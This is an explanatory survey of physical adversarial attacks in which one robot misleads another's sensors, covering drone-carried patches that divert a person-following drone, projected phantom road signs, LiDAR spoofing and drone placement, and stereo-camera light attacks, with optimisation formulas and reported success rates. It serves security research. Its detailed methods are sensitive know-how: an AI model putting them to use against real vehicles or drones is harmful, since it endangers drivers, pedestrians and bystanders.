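# Robot-to-robot adversarial attacks on autonomous perception

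## What it means for one robot to deceive another's sensors

A robot-to-robot adversarial attack is an attempt to mislead one robot's sensors with something that another robot brings into their range. The second robot may bring a printed pattern, a screen or a beam of light, or it may simply position its own body at a well-chosen spot. It is called the attacker robot, or carrier, and the robot whose sensors and software it misleads is the victim robot. Published work begins in 2019, with a drone that carried a projector, and the field is still small. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* that most research on fooling machine vision alters digital images directly. Such research puts nothing in front of a camera, so it involves no carrier.

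In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) used one real drone to lure another away from a person. The victim, a small drone, followed the person around a room and kept them in the middle of its camera image. When the other drone flew into view with a printed grey pattern on its side, the victim drifted away from the person, who was still in plain sight, and went where the other drone led it. However, the person distracted the victim again in the second half of the test.

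### From camera to motor

The victim in those flights ran PULP-Frontnet. *Fully Onboard AI-powered Human-Drone Pose Estimation* (Palossi, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2021) describes this neural network, which was built for a 27-gram drone about 10 centimetres across. The network takes a grey image of 160 by 96 pixels from a forward-facing camera and turns it into four numbers: how far the person is ahead, to the side, and up or down, and which way they face. A planning step converts these numbers into a setpoint, the position the drone should take to keep the person centred. Control loops then drive the motors to move the drone there, correcting its position 100 times a second and its tilt 500 times a second.

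The camera picks up the pattern, which causes the error in the network. Everything after the network works as designed. The drone's motion sensors, optical-flow camera and ground-distance sensor still measure its own flight correctly, so it flies steadily to the wrong place instead of crashing. None of them measures where the person is, so the drone has nothing to check the network's four wrong numbers against.

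Other robots have the same chain with different intermediate steps. Many tracking drones draw a box around the person and fly forward when the box shrinks, because a smaller box normally means the person has moved away. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) exploited this rule in *FlyTrap* with an umbrella whose pattern shrank the box, so the drone flew closer to the person carrying it. In a self-driving car, the network typically predicts waypoints, a short series of positions for the car to pass through, and a controller turns those into steering and acceleration.

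Three other kinds of attack can cause the same crash. Hacking changes the code or data on the robot's computer, for instance through the weaknesses in the Robot Operating System that *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) mentions. Radio jamming overpowers the signals a robot needs for control or navigation. False messages, such as another vehicle's report of a pedestrian who isn't there, arrive over a channel the victim trusts. A pattern carried by another robot requires no connection to the victim, and the victim's camera records a real object.

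### Adversarial examples and adversarial patches

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they made images that a person could hardly tell from the originals. For an image x, a wrong label l and a network f, they searched for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l.

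They also found that some of these images transfer, meaning that a change computed on one network also fools another. In one test on handwritten digits, the examples computed for one network caused it to misread every image and caused a smaller network to misread about 20 percent. Larger random noise caused the smaller network no errors.

Guesmi and colleagues reviewed 94 attacks and found no consensus on why this happens. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed it to the largely linear behaviour of the networks. If a score is roughly a weighted sum of pixels, changing every pixel by e in the direction of its weight moves the score by e times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Over thousands of pixels the total change is large, though each pixel changes too little to see. Another possible cause is training data that leaves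 out too many features.

An attacking drone can't invisibly alter every pixel in its victim's camera, but it can carry a printed image into view. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack of this kind. An adversarial patch is a visible image that replaces part of the scene and is computed to make a network give a wrong output. In the paper's demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. With a printed patch on the table beside the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. A picture of an ordinary toaster worked much less well, so the patch doesn't work only by resembling a toaster.

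The patched image is

x' = (1 - m) * x + m * d

Here x is the clean camera image and d is the patch, placed on a canvas of the same size. The mask m is 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 everywhere else, and the star means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch therefore replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the rest unchanged. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) uses this formula for robots that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement, and the work on cars uses it too. The attacker can choose the pixels under the mask almost freely, within what a printer or screen can show, but cannot change the others.

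A robot can disrupt how another robot perceives an object that neither of them is touching. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a pattern on a robot car's screen to change an object detector's label for a road sign elsewhere in the image. An object detector is a network that marks each object with a box, a label and a confidence score. The result contradicts what Brown and colleagues expected. They thought their patch worked because a classifier must name one thing per image, so they expected a detector to find a toaster at the patch and label the rest of the image as usual.

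### Training a patch for a world that moves

A pattern computed for one fixed photograph tends to stop working when the camera shifts or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the changes into the computation, a method they named expectation over transformation. In the form that Brown and colleagues used for patches, the goal is to find the d that maximises

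E[ log P(y | x') ]

where y is the output the attacker wants, P is the probability the network gives it, and E is the average over random scenes, positions, sizes and angles.

In practice, the program does this in a loop. It picks a random scene, then a random size, angle and position for the patch, and in many versions a random brightness. It pastes the patch in using the formula above, runs the network, and works out for every patch pixel whether a slightly lighter or darker value would make y more likely. It shifts the pixels slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with a new random draw. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists typical ranges of up to 15 degrees either way for rotation and 0.25 to 1.25 times the original for size. Hanfeld and colleagues added random perspective distortions to imitate how moving air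 distorts a sheet in flight.

Athalye and colleagues tested the attack on real objects by 3D-printing a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographing it from many viewpoints. The classifier labeled the turtle "rifle", the target they had picked at random, in 82 of 100 photographs and labeled it correctly in only 2. It labeled a printed baseball "espresso", the target for that object, in 59 of 100. These rates are averages over views, so they don't establish whether the attack will work from the particular view a victim has.

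Athalye and colleagues observed that an attack that must work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a stronger change to the object. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes flat patches as significantly limited against cameras on a robot arm's wrist, where the viewpoint changes constantly.

### How large the pattern appears

The size of a patch in the victim's image follows from the pinhole relation, the simplest model of a camera:

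pixels = focal length * width / distance

The focal length is in pixels, and the width and distance share a unit. With an illustrative focal length of 180 pixels, a patch 20 centimetres wide spans 180 * 0.20 / 1 = 36 pixels at 1 metre and 18 pixels at 2 metres.

As distance grows, a patch's area in the image shrinks faster than its width. In an image of 160 by 96 pixels, a square patch covers about 8 percent of the picture at 1 metre and about 2 percent at 2 metres. This matters most to an attacker who doesn't have the victim's network. When Brown and colleagues tried their patch on a phone app whose network they had not used, it worked only if it filled a significant fraction of the image. An attacker without the victim's network probably has to fly closer or carry a bigger patch.

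The same relation applies to sideways movement. If the carrier moves 10 centimetres to the side at a distance of 1 metre, the patch shifts 18 pixels across the image, and at 2 metres it shifts 9. The attacker can also work backwards from the patch's desired position and size in the image to the point in the room where the carrier must hover. Hanfeld and colleagues did this with a fuller camera model that includes lens distortion. They left out rotation in the image because an ordinary multirotor can't hover at a chosen tilt.

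If the victim then responds by moving closer, from 1 metre to 75 centimetres, the patch appears to grow from 36 pixels to 48, and the carrier must back away to restore the size the attacker planned for.

### What a moving carrier adds, and what it costs

An adversarial sticker on a wall affects only the robots that pass it. A robot carrying an adversarial object can hold its position relative to a moving victim, so the attack can last as long as the two travel together. The attack can also be very short. In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) hid a car from another vehicle's LiDAR by hovering two real drones at computed positions near the car. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The drones need to hover for only a few seconds and can then fly off to attack another vehicle, leaving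 nothing behind for an investigator to find.

A carrier can also change patterns. A drone with a different print on each side can switch by turning around. A screen switches faster, and Chahe and colleagues used one to show a different patch for each range of distances, so no single patch had to work at every distance.

Carrying patches has ordinary drawbacks, however, and the first is weight. In its datasheet for the *Crazyflie 2.1*, the drone model that carries PULP-Frontnet, Bitcraze recommends a payload of at most 15 grams and gives a flight time of 7 minutes. A 20-centimetre square of ordinary office paper, at 80 grams per square metre, weighs 3.2 grams, so four of them, one for each side of a box, weigh 12.8 grams without a frame. A single 40-centimetre square, the size needed to span 36 pixels at 2 metres, weighs the same. Hanfeld and colleagues assumed a limit of four patches per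 drone, partly because of weight.

Paper also creates drag. In the researchers' flights, the drag kept them from moving the attacker at high speed, and they gave this as the reason the victim strayed so far from the path they had planned for it. A robot carrying the paper must also know where the victim is, which isn't necessary with a sticker. The robot has to stay in view to have any effect, so the camera it misleads also films it, and anyone nearby with a phone can film it too.

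### Six questions to ask of any attack

A threat model describes an attacker's abilities and goals. Attacks that sound similar often differ greatly on one of these six points.

1. What does the attacker know? With white-box access the attacker has the victim's network and its parameters, and can compute directly how each patch pixel affects the output. With black-box access the attacker has neither. That second label covers two quite different situations: Zhu and colleagues could feed inputs to the victim's model and read its outputs, while other attackers get no answers at all and must rely on transfer. "Grey-box" is worse. Guesmi and colleagues use it for attacks that rely on transfer, but Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, use it for an attacker who has the model's weights and lacks only its live outputs and planned route. It is safer to ask what the attacker actually had.

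2. What carries the perturbation? There is the vehicle, which may be a robot, a person or a fixed object, and there is the medium, which may be paper, a screen or light. In the LiDAR attack with two drones, the drones' bodies were the medium.

3. Which sensor does it reach? A patch replaces pixels in a camera image. Against LiDAR, the usual attack adds points to the cloud, either by placing a real object or by firing laser pulses that the sensor takes for echoes. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) considers an attack vehicle that does the latter from the same lane or the next one, to make an obstacle appear about 5 metres ahead of the victim.

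4. What wrong output does the attacker want? An untargeted attack settles for any error. A targeted attack aims at one chosen output, such as "the person is one metre ahead and one metre to the left". For steering a robot the difference is large. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, point out that an untargeted attack gives no control over the outcome and might even improve the network's performance.

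5. Does the attacker watch the victim's response? Sun and colleagues put a rear-facing camera on the lead car. If the car behind turns less than planned, the display switches to a pattern that induces a sharper turn. This is easy to confuse with a closed-loop test, in which the victim acts on what it perceives and its movement changes what it sees next. The victim's loop can be closed while the attacker pays no attention to it, as with a poster that a car drives past.

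6. What counts as success? An attack success rate is the share of trials that meet a stated criterion, and the trial may be a frame, a run or a whole route. Athalye and colleagues counted photographs. Chahe and colleagues wanted a changed driving decision, such as stopping for a stop sign that wasn't there, and Sun and colleagues counted routes that ended at the attacker's destination. There is no simple conversion between these. A patch that fools the network in 80 percent of frames might divert a robot on every run or on none, depending on how the controller smooths its inputs and on whether the failures come scattered or all at the moment of the turn.

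## 2019 to 2022: drones and cars begin to carry false signals

In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) used a drone with a projector to make a driver-assistance device in a moving car report a speed limit of 90 km/h on a street where the limit was 30. They doubted that an attacker needed anything as complicated as an adversarial pattern, so they projected a picture of a speed-limit sign without tailoring it to the device's network.

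The device was a Mobileye 630 PRO, which has a camera behind the windscreen and a small display for the driver. It reads signs and gives warnings but doesn't steer or brake, so a false reading can cause harm only if the driver believes it. The researchers drove the car through a town while an operator positioned the drone to put the picture in the camera's view. They demonstrated the attack but did not report a success rate over repeated flights.

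The researchers took their measurements without the drone, using a projector on a tripod to show signs on a white screen while the car drove past at about 25 km/h. The device missed signs less than 16 centimetres across and recognised larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. Colour made no difference, and even a black-and-white sign worked. The device recognised none of the seven wrong outlines the researchers tried, which included a triangle and a star. They made 20 drives for each hour of the day and found that the attack could work at any hour, but worked best in the evening and at night.

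The attack worked with a projection lasting 100 milliseconds, but shorter ones failed, probably because of the camera's frame rate. A car at 25 km/h travels only about 70 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, so a drone would need to hold its position only briefly.

The researchers also projected 21 speed values that real signs don't use. The device ignored most of them but displayed 69 as 60, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. It seems to have matched what it detected to the closest sign it could recognize.

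The network correctly read a picture of a 90 km/h sign, but the device mistook the picture for a real sign, so these attacks don't use adversarial examples in the sense of the previous section. The attacker needs no copy of the network and needn't worry about transfer, since any system that reads real signs should read a good picture of one. The researchers preferred to fix this with digitally signed road signs, which would let the device check whether a sign is genuine without changing the network.

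### Phantoms on billboards and roads

The same group then attacked a car that acts on what its camera records. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) calls a projected or displayed picture a "phantom" if it has no depth but a driver-assistance system (ADAS) treats it as a real object. A Tesla on Autopilot braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of a road when a stop sign flashed in an advertisement on a digital billboard.

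The researchers report that the stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarising a *Wired* article, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye device. The researchers' figure comes from a more direct source, but a driver could easily miss a sign shown for either duration.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which had nothing to detect at the phantom's position. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for an obstacle that only the camera detects. Such a policy makes sense when a sensor fails, but it also lets a picture stop a car. The camera image did contain enough information to expose the phantoms. The group trained four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth, and together they caught 99.4 percent of phantoms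 with no false alarms.

The billboard and the projector were stationary in these tests. The researchers named a drone as a possible carrier, but later phantom attacks had even less to do with robots. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes false signs hidden in printed advertisements, which misled the same Mobileye model without the attacker being present. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector installed along a test track cast false lane lines onto the road. An attacker probably has little reason to fly a drone unless the goal is to reach one particular car.

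### Screens that hide the car carrying them

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, computed their patterns against a neural network. They fixed flat screens to a car and displayed patches meant to stop an object detector from detecting the car itself. Chahe and colleagues instead used their screen to target a road sign elsewhere in the image.

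The detector, YOLOv2, proposes many boxes in each image. Every box gets an objectness score, for how likely it is to contain anything, and a score for each class, such as "car". The researchers had white-box access. They filmed the car from many angles with the screens attached, pasted trial patches onto the screens in the footage, and adjusted the pixels to reduce

J = a * TV + max( objectness * P(car) )

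The maximum runs over all the boxes in the image, so the patch has to weaken even the best detection of the car. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low gives a smooth patch that a camera can capture clearly, and a sets the weight of the TV term. The researchers also tried replacing the product with objectness or the class score alone.

A large object like a car looks different from each side, and a screen on its back disappears from view as the camera moves around it. The researchers therefore divided the viewing angles into sectors and computed a separate set of patches for each. Their procedure shrinks the sectors until the success rate stops improving. When the camera enters a new sector, the screens switch to that sector's patches. A working version would need a sensor to locate the camera, but in the experiment the researchers switched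 the patches by hand.

They tested this in an underground car park, moving a phone camera around a parked car from 4 metres away. A frame counted as a success if the detector didn't detect a car in it. The table gives the best result among the three scoring methods.

| Camera's view | Patch sets shown in turn | Frames with no car reported |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 1 | 90% |
| Side | 2 | 12% |
| Back, 45 degrees | 1 | 74% |
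| Back, 45 degrees | 2 | 81% |
| Quarter circle, back and side | Best from each view | 80% |

The widely quoted 90 percent comes from the side view, with a patch that never changed. Switching patches raised the success rate by 7 percentage points at the back but made the attack ineffective at the side. Adding a second screen helped far more, raising the rate from 43 to 74 percent with unchanging patches. The experiment is good evidence that covering several sides of a car helps the attack, but weaker evidence that switching patches does.

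Some of the successful attacks would also have been harmless on a road, because the detector labelled the car a bus or a truck, which another vehicle would avoid too. When the researchers recomputed the patches to suppress all three labels, the detector reported no car, bus or truck in 72 percent of frames over the quarter circle. It often reported "cake", "boat", "person" or "traffic light" instead.

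Patches computed for one car worked in 71 percent of frames on a second car model of similar colour, and in 51 percent on a third that looked less like the first. They transferred badly between detectors, working in at most 14 percent of frames on YOLOv3, a close relative of YOLOv2, and not at all on two detectors with a different design. Outdoors at noon, the best success rate over the quarter circle fell from 80 to 23 percent because the screens reflected the sun into the camera.

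Hoory and colleagues had in mind a parked car watched by a drone, or a truck passing a speed camera. Their tests did not put the screens on a robot or a moving car.

### Objects at computed positions in a LiDAR scan

A LiDAR detector works from the positions of points, so the attacker has to change which points it receives. Zhu and colleagues used the two hovering drones introduced in the previous section to add a few points. This can make the detector miss a car even though the laser still hits the car and its points are still in the cloud. The detector recognises a car largely by the outline its points form, and a distant or partly blocked car returns few of them. A few extra points near the edge of the outline can distort it enough that the detector's confidence drops below the threshold for reporting a car.

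The researchers wanted the smallest set of places where an object would have this effect. For a set of places X, they defined L(X) as the highest confidence the detector gives to any box overlapping the car once points have been added at X. The car counts as hidden if

L(X) < 0.7

The search has two stages. The program first chooses up to 50 random places in a space of 4 by 4 by 1 metres above the car, adds points there and records L. It repeats this 1,000 times and keeps the sets of places that reduce confidence most. It then removes a few places at a time from those sets, keeping the ones whose removal makes confidence recover strongly and discarding as many others as it can. In more than half of the recorded scenes where the attack succeeded, two places or fewer were enough.

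Two further results explain why drones suit this attack. The shape of the object hardly matters, as long as it reflects laser light. In the digital tests, moving the points up to 40 centimetres from their computed positions barely changed the success rate, and a drone can stay within that distance in a light wind.

In the physical test, each drone added only three to five points to the LiDAR point cloud. One drone was too small to reflect reliably, so the researchers hung a piece of cardboard under it. They drove a car carrying the LiDAR towards the target car at about 2 metres per second, from 30 metres away to 5 metres away. The detector missed the target in 88.5 percent of 801 frames.

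The detector missed the target in 97 to 100 percent of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only about 80 percent at 5 to 10 metres, because a nearby car returns more points. The attack is therefore weakest just before a collision. The researchers drove the car themselves and counted frames, so the test doesn't show whether a self-driving car would have braked in time. The computed positions may also fail on another street, and the attacker would then have to repeat the search there.

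This is the clearest case from these years of robots carrying an attack on another vehicle's perception. The drones hovered, but Zhu and colleagues suggest they could also fly along with a moving target car.

An attacker could also use mirrors. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes flat mirrors that redirect LiDAR beams so that obstacles appear or vanish, and its tests of driving behaviour ran in a simulator. A mirror needs no electronics or timing, and a robot could carry one, but the mirrors in the paper were part of the surroundings.

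### Lasers and the problem of a moving target

Instead of placing an object in the scene, an attacker can fake its echo. LiDAR measures how long a pulse takes to return and computes

distance = c * t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. An echo from 5 metres away arrives after about 33 billionths of a second. The attacker's receiver picks up the victim's pulses, waits for a chosen time and fires a laser back at the sensor, which records a point where nothing exists.

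*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, published in 2019, proposed injecting false points into a car's LiDAR data from an attack vehicle. The paper first describes a failed attempt to fool the detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The false points covered only 8 degrees of the sensor's horizontal view, a strip about 70 centimetres wide at 5 metres. This is much narrower than a car, and the detector reported no obstacle.

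The researchers then used white-box access to choose the points that would most raise the detector's confidence. Ordinary optimisation succeeded only 30 percent of the time on average, because it got stuck on mediocre solutions. Sampling many starting positions beforehand raised the success rate to about 75 percent. In Apollo's simulator, one attack caused an emergency stop and another kept a car waiting at a traffic light indefinitely. The attack vehicle remained a proposal. The researchers measured the laser's effect on a real LiDAR unit but tested the driving decisions in simulation.

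Zhu and colleagues objected that a laser must hit a small sensor precisely, which is hard when the victim is moving. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) made the task easier by removing real points instead of adding a convincing fake object, so the false points didn't have to form any particular pattern. Many LiDAR units keep only the strongest echo in each direction, and the software discards points very close to the sensor as unreliable. A strong false echo at very short range therefore replaces the real one and is then discarded.

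The attack worked across 45 degrees, a gap nearly 4 metres wide at a distance of 5 metres. Using a tracking system to aim the laser, the researchers removed 90 percent of an obstacle's points with a 92.7 percent success rate while the victim vehicle drove at 5 km/h. That is walking speed, so the objection about moving targets still applied.

High speed no longer rules out hitting the sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a system that tracks and aims automatically, and used it to attack a car travelling at 60 km/h. When they tested how a vehicle running the Autoware driving software responds to removal, they went back to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities.

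Other papers still treat moving targets as a serious difficulty. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) notes that the false signal must stay synchronised with the vehicle's motion, and *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes laser spoofing as hard to sustain against mobile platforms. These findings are compatible with the 60 km/h result, since an attacker may briefly deceive a fast car but be unable to keep doing so for a whole journey.

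Some attackers who can hit a vehicle only briefly could choose a place where that does lasting damage. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) concern vehicles that find their position by matching LiDAR scans. In both, the attacker knows the route, as with an autonomous bus, and puts one laser beside it. *D-SLAMSpoof* adds false points that repeatedly move closer and farther away, so that successive scans no longer match properly. It cites an estimate that a position error of 29 centimetres can take a vehicle out of its lane on an ordinary road.

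No robot carried the laser in any of these experiments. The closest case is *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), in which a car with a human driver carried equipment that used electromagnetic interference instead of light. The car drove close to a victim car on a straight road at less than 10 km/h, in five 40-metre runs. When the equipment was within 4 metres of the victim's LiDAR, the interference hid a chosen object from the sensor with a success rate above 80 percent, presumably counted in frames.

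That experiment also suggests how a moving carrier helps. The main difficulty in the other driving scenario was aiming, because the angle to the sensor kept changing, while in the tailgating runs it was the changing distance and the car's vibration. Interference needs little aiming, so vibration affects it less than it would a laser. It is still unknown whether a laser on a robot could stay on target.

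### Lights that stop a flying drone

Many drones have neither LiDAR nor radar facing forward and judge distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, misled such cameras with two bright lights. A stereo camera finds the same feature in its left and right images and measures how far the feature has shifted between them. Its distance is then

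z = f * b / shift

where f is the focal length and b is the gap between the lenses. Nearby objects shift more, as a finger held before the face does when a person closes one eye and then the other.

The attacker places two lights a distance d apart and aims one at each lens, so that the beams cross. Each image then has a different light as its brightest spot. The matching software takes the two spots for one object, which makes the shift too large and the distance too small:

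false distance = z * b / (b + d)

In the researchers' example, the lenses are 12 centimetres apart, and the lights are 1 metre apart and 4 metres away. The false obstacle appears about 43 centimetres away (4 × 0.12 / 1.12). A strong light also reflects inside the lens and leaves a greenish spot on the opposite side of the image. The software can also match two of these spots, so the attack may work even when it doesn't match the lights.

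The attackers needed no access to the drone's software or images. They used projectors to make a commercial drone detect false obstacles near enough to trigger its avoidance system, from up to 13 metres away at night and 7 metres by day. In flight, the drone stopped and did not move forward even when the pilot pushed the throttle. The attackers also used two powerful flashlights to make it drift off course while it was following a person, and moved the lights to make it shake from side to side.

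These flights were made at only about 1 metre per second and a height of 2 to 3 metres. A faster or higher drone was harder to hit, and bright daylight weakened the false obstacles. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that a householder could use the attack to drive away a drone spying on their property.

People on the ground operated the projectors and flashlights, so this attack also targeted a moving robot without using another robot to carry the equipment. The researchers found that pushing a drone along a chosen path requires following it closely. Another drone might do that better than a person on foot, but it would have to keep two lights, spaced apart, aimed at two small lenses while both aircraft moved.

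### Winning by movement alone

In all the attacks above, the victim's system has false information about its surroundings. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed that a robot can lose to another even when its information is correct. Their experiments were all in simulation, where pairs of mostly humanoid robots competed in simple games. In one game, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Each robot has a policy, a network that turns observations into joint movements.

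The victims had learned to play by competing against other learning agents. The researchers froze a victim's policy and trained a new opponent against it by trial and error, rewarding the opponent only for winning. The opponent had no access to the victim's parameters and trained for less than 3 percent as many steps as the victim, but it still won reliably in several of the games. The blocker collapsed on the ground and moved its limbs in odd ways instead of learning to block, and the runner fell over without being touched.

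To test why the victim lost, the researchers hid the opponent from it by replacing the observed positions of the opponent's body with fixed values. The victim then did much better against the strange opponent, but worse against a normal one. Hiding the opponent did not change its physical strength or its position in the game, so it had evidently been winning through what the victim observed of it.

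A victim in this simulator receives the exact positions of its opponent's joints instead of camera images, and those positions remain accurate throughout the attack. It falls because its training didn't prepare it for an opponent that moves like this. Zhu and colleagues' drones are also real bodies whose positions the sensor measures correctly, but their victim's detector misses a car that is there. A second sensor could reveal that mistake. It wouldn't help the simulated runner, whose information about its opponent is already correct.

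To make a patch, an attacker needs a copy of the victim's perception network, or a network similar enough for the attack to transfer. Training an adversarial policy instead requires millions of practice steps against the victim's whole behaviour, which is feasible in a simulator where the victim's policy stays fixed. To use such a policy against a physical robot, an attacker would probably need both the robot's own policy and a simulator accurate enough for the learned movements to work in the real world.

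## 2023: a drone carries a computed patch in front of another drone

In the earlier experiments, drones carried a projector or a piece of cardboard, and Hoory and colleagues showed their computed patches on screens fixed to a parked car. Hanfeld and colleagues combined the two approaches by having a drone carry a computed patch. Their workshop paper, *Flying Adversarial Patches*, tests the method only on stored camera images. The kidnapping paper, which they presented in Boston in December 2023, adds more patches, a rule for steering the attacker and flights with two real drones. Hanfeld, Hönig and colleagues had announced the plan in a 2022 poster, *Adversarial Attacks On Aerial Vehicle Policies*.

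### Earlier attacks on drones

Other researchers had already attacked the networks that drones use, but without a moving carrier. Hanfeld and colleagues describe two attacks by Tian and colleagues on DroNet, a network that turns a drone's camera image into a steering angle and a probability of collision. The attacks changed single images to push the output as far as possible from its original value. Raja and colleagues attacked a network that detects damage on bridges and does not affect where the drone flies.

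In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Yaakoby and colleagues used a patch at a fixed place in the scene. The drone they attacked used visual odometry, which estimates the camera's movement between consecutive images and adds up these movements to track the drone's position. Errors therefore accumulate. For example, if the estimated direction is wrong by 5 degrees just once, the estimated position will be about 87 centimetres to one side of the true position after the drone flies another 10 metres.

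The researchers placed the patch on a building in a simulated city, like a large advertisement, and chose its pixels to maximize the error in the estimated position. They also made recordings with a real drone in an indoor arena, with a screen at the edge for the patch. The table gives this error as a share of the distance travelled.

| Setting | Distance | Patch computed for that flight | One patch for all flights | One patch, new flights |
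|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city | 10 m | 103% | 80% | 61% |
| Real recordings | 1.56 m | 34% | 22% | 19% |

The simulated patch filled 22.2 percent of the camera's view and the real one only 8.8 percent, which may explain much of the difference. Odometry drifts even without a patch, so the attack didn't cause all of this error. In the one closed-loop test, where a simulated drone steered by its own estimates, the error reached 71 percent after 45 metres, but it was already large without the patch. Scrambled versions of the patch slightly reduced the error, so the damage came from the arrangement of the pixels, not their brightness.

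Nemcovsky and colleagues could make a drone lose track of its position, but they could not control the direction of the error. Hanfeld and colleagues wanted to control that direction.

### The victim's network and its steering rule

They chose PULP-Frontnet, the person-following network for palm-sized drones, because its trained parameters were public. The network is small, with about 304,000 parameters. *Training on the Fly* (2024), a paper about drones that retrain their networks onboard, still used it as a baseline.

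Palossi and colleagues trained the network on recordings of people walking around a room while a motion-capture system measured their true positions. On people it had not been trained on, the network's largest version was off by an average of about 20 centimetres in each horizontal direction and 10 centimetres in height. It was much worse at judging which way a person faced, with an average error of about 28 degrees.

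That last number affects where the drone flies. In Palossi and colleagues' controller, the drone heads for a point 1.3 metres in front of the person:

goal = person + 1.3 * facing

Here "person" is the reported position and "facing" is an arrow of length 1 in the direction the person faces. A filter first smooths the reports over time, and the controller limits the drone's speed to 1 metre per second.

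Suppose a patch makes the network predict a person 1 metre ahead and 1 metre to the left. If the predicted person faces in the direction opposite to the drone's line of sight, the goal is 1 metre to the left and 30 centimetres behind the drone, so the drone moves sideways to the left. If the predicted person faces the drone itself, the goal is only 11 centimetres away, and the drone mostly turns.

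Hanfeld and colleagues chose target values for the three position coordinates but not for the facing direction. Only the network was public, so they had to write their own flight code, which they describe as keeping the person in the centre of the view. If their code uses the facing direction as the original does, the attacker did not control everything that moved the victim.

### Where the patch appears in the image

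The attacker must choose the patch's pixels and also where the patch appears in the victim's image. The papers describe its appearance with a 3-by-3 placement matrix, which amounts to two equations:

u' = s * (u * cos a - v * sin a) + tx

v' = s * (u * sin a + v * cos a) + ty

A point (u, v) on the patch appears at (u', v') in the camera image. The scale s sets the patch's size, a is its rotation angle, and tx and ty shift it horizontally and vertically.

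Hanfeld and colleagues set a to zero, because a multirotor that tilts accelerates sideways instead of hovering. Without rotation, the equations shrink to

u' = s * u + tx

v' = s * v + ty

and each remaining number corresponds to a movement the attacker can make. Flying closer raises s, and moving sideways or changing height alters tx or ty.

The placement is also differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how the network's output would change if the patch moved or grew slightly. The program can therefore improve the placement in small steps, as it improves the pixels.

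In the kidnapping paper, the researchers kept s between 0.2 and 0.4. An unscaled patch is as large as the camera image, so at these scales it covered 4 to 16 percent of the image. With the illustrative values used earlier, a patch 20 centimetres wide and a camera with a focal length of 180 pixels, the attacker would have to hover about 56 centimetres to 1.1 metres from the victim's camera.

### What the program minimises

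For a single patch P, the program reduces the loss

L = average over images C of the sum over targets k of || p_k - f( place(C, P, T_k) ) ||

Here p_k is a false position that the attacker wants the network to output, and T_k is the placement of the patch for that target. The function "place" pastes the patch into the image, f is the network, and the double bars mean the straight-line distance between two positions. If the target is 1 metre ahead and 1 metre to the right, and the network outputs a person's position as 1.1 metres ahead, 0.8 metres to the right and 0.2 metres too high, the distance is the square root of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.3 metres.

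Only the placement T_k changes between targets, so the same printed patch P must make the network predict a person on the left when it appears in one part of the image and on the right when it appears in another. The attacker can then steer the victim by changing its own position, which suits a drone that can carry only a few sheets of paper.

The images show people in many places, and the patch must work on all of them. The workshop paper used 4,028 images from PULP-Frontnet's test set. For the kidnapping paper, the researchers added 2,116 images taken in flight in their own laboratory, to make the patches more robust to a change of surroundings. They held back a tenth of the images for testing. The test images came from the same recordings as the rest, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that a patch would work in an unfamiliar room.

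### Four ways to search

The papers compare four ways of finding the pixels and the placements. One of them, fixed optimisation, picks the placements at random and then adjusts only the pixels. It follows Thys and colleagues, who had designed a patch that hides people from an object detector.

Joint optimisation adjusts the pixels and the placements together. It is quick, but it makes only small changes, so it can settle on a placement that is better than those nearby but much worse than one on the other side of the image.

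Split optimisation first improves the pixels while holding the placements fixed. It then holds the pixels fixed and, for each target, makes small adjustments to the current placement and 19 random ones. It keeps the best of these and returns to the pixels.

Hybrid optimisation runs the joint method first. It then keeps the patch unchanged and searches for better placements the way the split method does.

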